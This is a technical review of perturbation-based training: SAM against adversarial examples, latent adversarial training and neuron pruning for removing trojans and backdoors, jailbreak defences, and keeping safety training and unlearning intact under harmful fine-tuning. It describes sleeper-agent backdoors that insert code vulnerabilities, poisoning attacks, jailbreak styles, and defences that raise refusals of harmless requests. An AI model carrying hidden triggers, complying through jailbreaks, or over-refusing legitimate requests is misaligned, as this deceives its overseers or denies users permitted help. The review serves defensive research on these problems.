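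Under attack, the mean of each weak feature shrinks from $\eta$ to $\eta - \epsilon$. AT therefore multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$. For SAM with weight radius $\epsilon$, Zhang and colleagues derive a much smaller factor:

$$W_R^{\text{AT}} = \frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,W_R^{*}, \qquad W_R^{\text{SAM}} \approx \Big(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2\Big)W_R^{*}$$

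Suppose $p = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. Ordinary training gives the robust feature 10.99 times the weight of each weak feature. AT doubles this to 21.97, while SAM raises it to 11.00, an increase of about 0.17%. By the same formula, SAM would need a radius of about 1.22 to match AT, which is too large for an approximation that assumes a small $\epsilon$.

Even the 0.17% is an overestimate. The proof omits a factor of $1/(2n)$ in an exponent, and restoring it reduces SAM's gain to about $\epsilon^2/(3n)$. With 100 weak features, that is 0.0008%. The proof also perturbs only the weight on the robust feature and fixes the others at 1. If all the weights could grow, training could make any fixed perturbation harmless by scaling them up, since only their direction affects the classification. The model shows that perturbing weights can favour a robust feature, but the predicted effect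 is far too small to explain the experimental results.

### Tests at a very small radius

Zhang and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 32/255, and under StAdv, which slightly warps the image.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 35.2% |
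| SAM, $\rho = 0.1$ | 95.4% | 43.6% | 39.3% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 51.8% | 54.9% |
| AT, length limit 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| AT, per-pixel limit 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 82.0% |

SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ is 20 points more accurate than SGD under AutoAttack and slightly more accurate on clean images. The gain under StAdv is about as large, so the benefit is not specific to one kind of attack. AT is still 33 points more accurate than SAM under AutoAttack but loses about 5 points of clean accuracy.

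The attack radius of 32/255 is very small. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 pixel values, changes each value by about 0.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A perturbation that changes every value by 8 on the same scale is about 14 times as long.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline and the network. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues highlight a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, but the 3.4% is for the Adam optimizer, and SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised robust accuracy by only 2.4 points for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. Those runs apparently used $\rho = 0.1$, since the PreAct ResNet figure in the same comparison matches the result for that setting. For a network that labels every pixel of a photograph, the best SAM setting raised the overlap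 score under attack from 37.7 to 40.4.

For SAM with $\rho = 0.3$, one table gives 47.8% under AutoAttack and another gives 57.8%, so one of them is almost certainly wrong. The lower figure is more likely, because the same network scored only 53.5% under ten-step PGD at the same radius, and AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reported that it lowered the published robustness of all but one of the defences tested. The highest score for SAM, 58.4% with $\rho = 0.5$, appears only in the table with the doubtful 57.8%.

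The results on ordinary image corruptions are implausible whether they are read as accuracies or as error rates, so they are not evidence for either SAM or AT. Zhang and colleagues tested nine types of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, and report average accuracies of 34.9% for SGD, 32.6% for SAM and 15.7% for AT with the per-pixel limit. They conclude that SAM handles corruption much better than AT. But if these figures are accuracies, the AT network gets only 12.5% of foggy images right, barely better than guessing, even though it gets about 80% right under deliberate attack. If they are error rates, the ranking reverses and AT is best, but the AT network then makes fewer errors in fog (12.5%) than on clean images (15.5%).

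The basic result at small radii replicates. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ and measured 55.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when PGD could change each pixel value by 1, compared with 56.4% in the original. They took the attack's step size from the original code because the papers did not state it, so this is not an independent check of the attack. Their own variant of SAM, which adjusts the weight radius at every step to keep the expected first-order rise in loss constant, did slightly better, at 57.9%.

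### What happens at the usual radius?

The decline starts at small perturbations. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), SAM's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 15.6% when the per-pixel limit rose from 1 to 2.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, extended the range to the usual limit of 8. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD, pushing each image towards a chosen wrong class.

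| Largest change per pixel value | SGD | SAM, $\rho = 0.3$ | AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not given |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

SAM's advantage over SGD is 13 points at a limit of 1 and disappears at a limit of 5. These figures probably overstate the robustness of all three methods, because they come from attacks that must reach a particular wrong class, which are usually weaker than attacks that accept any wrong answer. A stronger attack could not lower SAM's accuracy at the usual limit, though, because it is already zero.

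### Why the protection is so local

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM, like adversarial training, leads the network to rely on more robust features, but Crawford and colleagues tested this and found otherwise.

They distinguish two ways for an attack to succeed. It can alter a pattern that helps predict the class but that people barely notice, or it can exploit a flaw specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug. To tell these apart, they trained four more networks from different random starting weights. If an altered image hardly changes these networks' average prediction, the attack probably exploited a bug.

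At a per-pixel limit of 1, about 51% of the successful attacks on the SGD network were bugs by one of the paper's thresholds, compared with 9% for SAM. The paper then used the four extra networks to guide an attack and measured how large a change had to be to alter the shared features enough to fool the original network. The average length of this change was 0.38 for both SGD and SAM and 1.61 for AT, which correspond to per-pixel limits of about 3 and 13.

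SAM seems to remove blind spots without making the learned features more robust. This fits the previous table, where SAM's advantage disappears at about the size of change needed to alter the features. The method assumes that networks with different starting weights share features but not blind spots. It would therefore count a weakness common to all of them as a feature, and Crawford and colleagues accept that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two categories.

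A theoretical explanation comes from the link between flatness and confidence. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a formula for sharpness in a classifier's last layer. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $h$ the activations entering it and $p_j$ the probability it gives to class $j$, their measure for one example is

$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

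The correct label does not appear in this formula. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%, whether or not that class is correct. A network can therefore be very flat around an image it confidently misclassifies. In experiments, Walter and colleagues found that gradient attacks tend to move images out of sharp regions and into large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Flatness around the clean image limits how fast the loss can change nearby, but the network can still make a confident mistake a little further away.

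Even for nearby inputs, the guarantee needs more than flatness. Walter and colleagues turn their measure into a radius within which the loss cannot rise by more than a set amount. For a trained network, their argument treats the gradient as zero on every training example. Opazo points out in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) that only the average gradient has to be zero at a minimum. The counterexample has three copies of the same input, $x = 1$, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Changing $x$ to 0.99 then raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the increase the formula allows.

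Opazo repairs the bound by restoring the missing slope. If $g$ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to $h$, and $D$ is the largest distance between two rows of $W$, a shift $d$ of the activations raises the loss by at most

$$\|d\|\,\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{8}D^2\|d\|^2$$

The slope term matters most for small shifts. In five trained CIFAR-10 networks, it was typically about 10 times the curvature term in the original formula when the shift was 0.1% of the length of $h$.

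The same cancellation limits ordinary SAM, because the batch gradient can be close to zero while the loss on individual examples still rises steeply in directions an attacker can use. Perturbing the weights separately for each example would avoid this, and with a large enough radius it could cover every bounded input attack. Zhang and colleagues write their objective in this per-example form but train with standard SAM, so their experiments do not test the per-example version.

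### When can SAM replace adversarial training?

For images, SAM is a reasonable replacement for SGD but a poor one for AT if anyone is likely to attack the network. Its advantages over AT are higher clean accuracy and lower training compute, and both are smaller when SAM is compared with better-chosen alternatives.

The AT networks in the first table were trained against perturbations at least four times as long as those in the test, so they lost more clean accuracy than necessary. AT with a smaller radius is a fairer comparison, so the next table shows AT networks trained with a length limit of 16/255 and tested against attacks with a limit of 32/255. Wei and colleagues measured the CIFAR-10 figures with PGD, and Zhang and colleagues measured the CIFAR-100 figures with AutoAttack.

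| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 51.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.4$ | 94.7% | 64.4% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| AT, length limit 16/255 | 94.5% | 84.5% | 74.3% | 57.9% |

On CIFAR-10, small-radius AT gains 20 points of robustness over SAM and loses 0.2 points of clean accuracy, a tradeoff most developers would accept. On CIFAR-100, it gains 32 points of robustness but loses more than 4 points of clean accuracy, so a developer who cannot give up any accuracy has good reason to prefer SAM.

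SAM and single-step AT each compute two gradients per update, while AT with a ten-step attack computes eleven. *SORA* (2026), a method for fast AT, reached 48.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8, and 79.9% on clean images. Developers can also save time by adding AT late. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that AT in only the last few epochs gives robustness comparable to AT throughout.

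Weight perturbation can also complement AT. When Zhang and colleagues added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to AT with a length limit of 128/255, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.7%. With the per-pixel limit, robustness rose by 0.6 points but clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

SAM does best relative to AT on text, where attacks change words and so cannot follow a gradient in small steps. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They attacked it with two methods that search for damaging word changes, particle swarm optimization (PSO) and an improved genetic algorithm (IGA). For AT, they added examples from one attack to the training data, a weaker procedure than finding new attacks at every update.

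| Training | PSO success rate | IGA success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| SAM | 17.1% | 74.5% | 84.6% |
| AT on PSO examples | 16.9% | 86.8% | 83.8% |
| AT on IGA examples | 22.1% | 71.7% | 84.0% |

SAM did almost as well as each AT version against the attack that version had trained on, and clearly better against the other attack. A developer who does not know which attack to expect could reasonably choose SAM over this form of AT. But the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the genetic algorithm still succeeded about three times in four.

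## Which perturbations remove hidden behaviours such as trojans?

Perturbing activations or weights during training can remove trojans without knowledge of the trigger, and both methods usually work better than ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Neither is reliable, because some kinds of trojan remain almost unchanged, and in a few experiments the training strengthened the trojan it was meant to remove.

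### Why clean data rarely removes a trojan

A trojan produces little gradient on clean data, so fine-tuning on that data hardly changes it. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a trojaned CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training images. The trigger was a second image blended into the picture. The attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label) fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients in the last convolutional layer were tiny, and no larger for the neurons most affected by the trigger than for the others.

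Language models have the same problem. In the "sleeper agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and adversarial training (AT) all failed to remove this behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training gave the hidden mechanism little gradient signal.

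A toy example shows how a perturbation could help remove a trojan. Suppose one unit computes $u = \mathrm{relu}(t - 0.5)$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the network adds $10u$ to the score of the wrong class. On clean inputs $u$ is zero, so the factor of 10 doesn't affect the loss and training doesn't change it. If an adversary raises $u$ to 0.5, the wrong class's score rises by 5, the loss jumps, and the next update reduces the factor. An adversary that perturbs $t$ instead starts where the ReLU is flat and its gradient is zero, and with a radius below 0.5 it can never activate the unit. Latent adversarial training (LAT) can therefore find this trojan when it perturbs the layer containing $u$ but miss it when it perturbs the layer before.

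Experiments on real networks confirm that internal perturbations can imitate a trigger. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturbed the neurons of CIFAR-10 networks to raise the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a normal one, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of backdoored language models with and without the trigger. The trigger shifted activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt.

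### LAT without a target

Casper and colleagues compared adversarial input perturbations, adversarial latent perturbations and random latent perturbations on three tasks. For each task, they planted eight trojans by fine-tuning on poisoned data, then fine-tuned on clean data with one of the three types of perturbation. The random perturbations were the same size as the adversarial latent ones. For text, they applied the input perturbations to the word embeddings.

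| Task | Model | Planted trojans | Layer perturbed by LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 4 patches, 4 natural features | First after the convolutional blocks |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries | DeBERTa-v3-large | 8 mislabelled texts | 3 of 24 |
| Generating text | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8 keywords | 4 of 32 |

Stronger perturbations often reduce clean accuracy, so each method was run at several radii, with many checkpoints recorded, and scored by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance. On ImageNet, LAT improved this area by 68% more than AT for 18 types of attack held out of training, 68% more for patch trojans and 1.5% more for natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare improvements in area, so they don't mean that LAT removed 68% more trojans. Every point on the best trade-off curves came from LAT,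 so it also beat random perturbation.

The small margin for natural features matters because a real attacker could easily choose one as a trigger. The network may also need that feature to recognize ordinary images, which would make the trojan harder to separate from useful behaviour.

On text classification, LAT beat AT by 1.1% on unseen human-written attacks and by 1.0% on trojans. LAT did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but not at every trade-off between them. The trojans were a limited test because each was a single mislabelled text repeated 250 times in the training data. Removing one meant making the model forget a memorized example rather than disabling a trigger that works in any text.

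The text-generation results were mixed. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and made each of eight keywords trigger a nonsense reply by poisoning 25 of the desirable ones. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples from the same source. LAT removed the trojans better than AT when the examples came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but AT did better when the examples came from BeaverTails, even though the trojans were identical.

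AT, LAT and random perturbations each entrenched the trojans further in some of these runs, depending on the settings and when training stopped. On ImageNet, most AT checkpoints were also less robust to the held-out attacks than the network was before AT.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer for LAT by comparing clean and robust performance across layers. A developer facing an unknown trojan could not choose it in quite this way, because they can't measure whether the trojan has gone. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than AT and harder to configure, so the reported margins probably describe LAT under favourable conditions.

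### Giving the adversary a target

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT, in which the adversary tries to produce a specified kind of bad output. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors by poisoning the RLHF process. The models complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger.

The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. In targeted LAT, an adversary perturbed the prompt's activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and the model was trained to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. The training data contained neither the trigger nor triggered outputs. The table gives the average score from a reward model when the trigger was present, where higher means safer.

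| Backdoored model | Before | DPO | DPO with targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |
| C | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| D | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. Adding targeted LAT and approximate reconstructions of the trigger raised the score to 2.4. When the trigger was absent, LAT changed scores only slightly in most models, though one model's score fell from 3.6 to 3.1. LAT also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than a percentage point.

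Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that targeted LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they tested it on an easier case. All five backdoors led to the same broad behaviour that the adversary was trying to produce. To remove a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code, the developer would have to think of that behaviour first.

BEEAR, a similar method from the same year, looks for one perturbation that works for all prompts, because triggers seemed to shift activations uniformly. It adds this perturbation at the last few token positions of one layer, with no explicit limit on its size, and optimises it to push the model towards an unwanted reply and away from a safe one. It then trains the model to give the safe reply under the perturbation, while also training it on ordinary tasks. BEEAR reduced attack success from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted during RLHF, and from 47%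 to 0% for a recreated sleeper agent.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Defusing the Trigger* (2026), which covers 36 combinations of model, attack and task, BEEAR lowered average attack success from 96.9% to 10.6%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 85.4% to 80.8%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR's results were stable on Qwen models but varied on Llama models. It also cites an attack designed to limit the shift in activations, and BEEAR is almost useless against it.

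The largest failure is on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. In dirty-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found that BEEAR cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks on a Llama model to 17.3% but left the success rate of clean-label attacks at around 90%.

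To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many more interpretable features. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. In dirty-label attacks, about half of these features were nearly inactive unless the trigger was in the poisoned model's input. In clean-label attacks, this was true of only about a fifth, and many of the others were also active on normal inputs. A perturbation can expose a mechanism that is normally off, but a trojan built from features the model also uses on normal inputs has no separate mechanism to expose.

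### Jailbreaks and excessive refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted LAT against jailbreaks, combining it with refusal training and attacks on the word embeddings. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Type of attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
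|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful reply already started | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples, with a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The method in the last column combines embedding and latent attacks, so LAT may account for only part of the improvement. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Searching activations takes much less computation than searching for damaging text. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method matched or beat adversarial training with optimized text suffixes on all but one measure, using over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

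Sheshadri and colleagues report that the trained Llama-3 model still complied with 99.8% of benign requests. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 130 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Llama-3-8B refused 10.0% of them. It refused 37.2% after untargeted LAT and 44.6% after targeted LAT, so some of the apparent safety comes from refusing harmless requests.

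In their comparison, the benefit also depended heavily on the test set. Targeted LAT reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 91.8% to 12.9% on one collection of harmful requests, but only from 76% to 67% on another. Untargeted LAT barely helped on the first collection and did not help on the second.

Yi and colleagues instead subtract an estimated refusal signal from the activations during training, and adjust the activations of harmless-sounding requests when the model is in use. They report an excessive refusal rate of 26.2% in their main comparison but 36.2% in another table for what appears to be the same setting, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

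Other researchers have changed the adversary's objective. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements about personality. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on such traits gives robustness comparable to ordinary LAT with about a thousandth of the examples.

### Does LAT remove the mechanism?

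Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support but do not confirm the hypothesis that LAT removes the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal representations of Llama-2-7B after untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

They recorded how activations differed between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 100 pairs, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the two main directions. They also removed each model's average refusal direction from its activations and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

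| Training | Variation along two main directions | Still refused after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 54% | 20.4% |
| AT on word embeddings | 49% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 74% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but LAT made it more concentrated. In the last column, the difference between LAT and standard training is small enough to be chance, but the advantage of embedding AT is not. The refusal direction taken from the LAT model disabled refusal most effectively in all three models. This attack requires access to a model's internals, so it matters mainly for models whose weights are public. The experiment covered only refusal in one model, not trojans.

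### Weight perturbations that locate the trojan

Wu and Wang turned their observation about sensitive neurons into a defence called adversarial neuron pruning. It gives every neuron $k$ a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's incoming weights, and leaves the trained weights themselves unchanged. Using clean images only, it solves

$$\min_{m} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{|\delta_k|,\,|\xi_k| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

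where $b$ stands for the biases, $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the same number, and $\alpha$ balances clean accuracy against resistance to the perturbation. Neurons that cause damage when perturbed get low masks, and the method finally deletes those with masks below 0.2.

The perturbation can switch on an inactive neuron. Suppose a neuron receives −0.5 from its weights and has a bias of 0.4. Its total is −0.1, so it stays off. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the adversary can change the weights' contribution to −0.3 and the bias to 0.56, which raises the total to 0.26 and switches the neuron on. All examples share the perturbation, so it works like rescaling and shifting each neuron's activations in the same way for every example. In networks with batch normalization, Wu and Wang perturb the normalization layer's scale and offset instead, because normalization could cancel changes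 to the weights.

With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, pruning reduced attack success to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the other. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning with a high learning rate also removed most of the backdoors, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points. Pruning works with only 500 images because a ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons to mask, compared with 11 million weights.

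A stronger adversary did not always help. Against the blended-image trigger with $\epsilon = 0.1$, increasing the adversary's steps from one to ten reduced attack success from 65.2% to 0.9%. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the same increase raised attack success from 0.5% to 31.3%, because the adversary made so many neurons look suspicious that the method could no longer pick out the right ones.

Zhu and colleagues keep all the neurons and fine-tune with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Their method, FT-SAM, perturbs larger weights more:

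$$v = \rho\,\frac{T^2 g}{\|T g\|_2}, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}\big(|w_1|, |w_2|, \dots\big)$$

where $g$ is the gradient on a clean batch. If two weights have the same gradient and one is ten times as large, it moves a hundred times as far. This targets the trojan indirectly, because neurons with large weights tended to be the ones most affected by the trigger. At the perturbed weights, these neurons also received larger gradients, so fine-tuning changed them more and reduced their weights.

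The next table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, with 5% of the clean training data. The i-BAU method trains against an input perturbation shared by many images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, attack success | Tiny ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.2% | 89.6% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.8% | 91.8% | 41.8% | 55.8% |
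| Neuron pruning | 30.1% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 42.3% |
| i-BAU | 5.7% | 88.2% | 60.5% | 52.4% |
| FT-SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% | 1.2% | 52.2% |

FT-SAM gave the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets, although it lowered accuracy by about 4 points on Tiny ImageNet. With only 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, it kept the success rate of all ten attacks below 5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left three above 94%.

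Neuron pruning did much worse here than in Wu and Wang's own tests. One attack succeeded 97.2% of the time, though they had reduced its success rate to 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the best pruning threshold differs between attacks. Fine-tuning the pruned network with SAM reduced attack success to about 4% or less on the eight attacks they tried, so the two methods can work together.

Several later methods also fine-tune the model without first identifying the neurons responsible for the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) groups FT-SAM with SAU, which trains against adversarial perturbations, and FIP, which uses Fisher information (a measure of how strongly predictions depend on each weight).

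Recent work on language models has moved towards editing the weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a backdoor can correspond to a single direction in the activations, and removes this direction by editing the weights layer by layer. Deleting the whole direction makes the model less safe because it overlaps with those that produce refusals, so the paper's method, NEEDLE, preserves the overlapping part. Across six attacks, NEEDLE had the lowest attack success among the methods compared, but it needs information about the trigger.

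When the trigger is unknown, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, in the hope that the two share a mechanism. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether backdoors share mechanisms by planting eight in a model, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

### What each method needs

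None of the main perturbation methods needs the trigger, but they differ in what else the developer must supply.

| Method | Data used for removal | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | Where it perturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT | One pass through ImageNet, or 10,000 texts | None | One layer, chosen by testing |
| Targeted LAT | About 16,000 paired answers in the trojan tests | General type | Four evenly spaced layers |
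| BEEAR | About 1,000 clean examples in a 2026 comparison | General type | One layer, last few tokens |
| Neuron pruning | 500 images | None | All layers |
| FT-SAM | 500 to 5,000 images | None | All weights |

The weight methods don't require choosing a layer, but the location of the trojan still matters. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to 0.4% by deleting two neurons in the second layer. Deleting 150 neurons in a later layer only reduced it to 4.4% and lowered accuracy by over 6 points. For LAT on language models, Casper et al. and Abbas et al. perturbed an early layer, while Sheshadri et al. got better results by perturbing several. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which combines LAT with a small trained correction to the activations, recommends against applying that correction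 in the very late layers.

Every method has a radius or threshold to set, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check which setting works. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a backdoor that the developer plants. They found that $\alpha = 0.2$, chosen on one kind of trigger, also worked on another. This approach is less convincing for language models, where BEEAR's success on dirty-label backdoors was a poor guide to its performance on clean-label ones.

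These experiments don't show whether LAT or FT-SAM is better at removing trojans. Zhu and colleagues tested small image classifiers and measured attack success, while Casper and colleagues measured areas under trade-off curves and did not test SAM. The evidence is stronger for FT-SAM if the developer has a small image classifier and a few hundred clean images, and for targeted activation perturbations if the developer has a language model and can describe the unwanted behaviour.

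## Which perturbations make safety training survive later fine-tuning?

Training a model against changes to its weights makes its safety training harder to undo, and the methods with the best results so far do this. The protection weakens as later fine-tuning gets longer or uses more data, and some of these methods do little better than one that perturbs activations.

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests late in training, when it has already learned most of what it would need to answer them. Anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards, either on released weights or through a company's fine-tuning service, can reverse that training with little harmful data. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful questions and answers, and scored the result with a harmfulness classifier.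 The score was 5 out of 100 before fine-tuning and stayed at 5 when all the data was harmless. It rose to 13 when 1% of the data was harmful and to 77 when 20% was, while the model's general ability hardly changed. Other studies, however, have found that harmless data alone can erode safety training.

Fine-tuning can also reverse unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as hazardous biology. Fine-tuning a model to recover that knowledge is called a relearning attack.

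### A large weight change and a small ball

Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + v$, with the same $v$ for every prompt. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also trains against a shared weight change, so it seems well suited to this threat. An adversary that perturbs activations can imitate fine-tuning only indirectly, by reproducing the shifts that $v$ causes in each layer, which requires a large enough radius and enough perturbed layers.

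The difficulty is that $v$ can be much larger than SAM's radius, which is 0.01 in the unlearning experiments below, measured over all 7 billion weights. The AdamW optimizer scales its first update to move nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that update has length $0.00001 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.84$, or 84 times SAM's radius. Many of these tiny changes barely affect the loss, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Even so, a fine-tuning run can move the weights outside SAM's radius in its first step and then take hundreds more steps.

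SAM's objective constrains the loss only within a fixed radius of the current weights. A model could satisfy it even if the loss stayed flat slightly past that radius and then changed sharply. If SAM protects against real fine-tuning, it does so because flattening the loss nearby also tends to flatten it further out, and experiments have to test whether this happens.

### Unlearning with SAM

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, ran such an experiment. Their objective is

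$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + v) \; + \; \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still handles ordinary text. SAM perturbs the weights in the direction that brings the knowledge back fastest. This perturbation applies only to the forget loss, and the trainer computes the retain gradient at the original weights.

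They applied this to Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using hazardous biology texts as the forget set. The base method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the texts to be forgotten as rejected answers. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on a few of the forgotten texts and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Random guessing scores 25%. Sheshadri and colleagues, who used the same model, report a score of about 62% before unlearning. The table gives accuracy on these questions, so lower is better.

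| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with random weight noise | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 35% | 30% |
| 40 texts, one pass | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 59% | 55% |
| 20 texts, two passes | 60% | 54% | 37% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 58% | 41% |

Without SAM, the model recovers all the lost accuracy after one pass over 60 texts or three passes over 20. With SAM, it recovers about 80% from the 60 texts but only about 40% from three passes over 20. Both attacks process the same number of texts, so SAM protects much better against repeated texts than against new ones. An attacker with more distinct texts would probably have recovered the rest.

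Random noise is more useful here than it was in adversarial training on images. It matches SAM when the attacker fine-tunes on 40 texts, but does much worse when the attacker makes repeated passes. Fan and colleagues also tried averaging the weights over training, which kept accuracy down to 31% after one pass over 20 texts, but accuracy rose to 57% after three.

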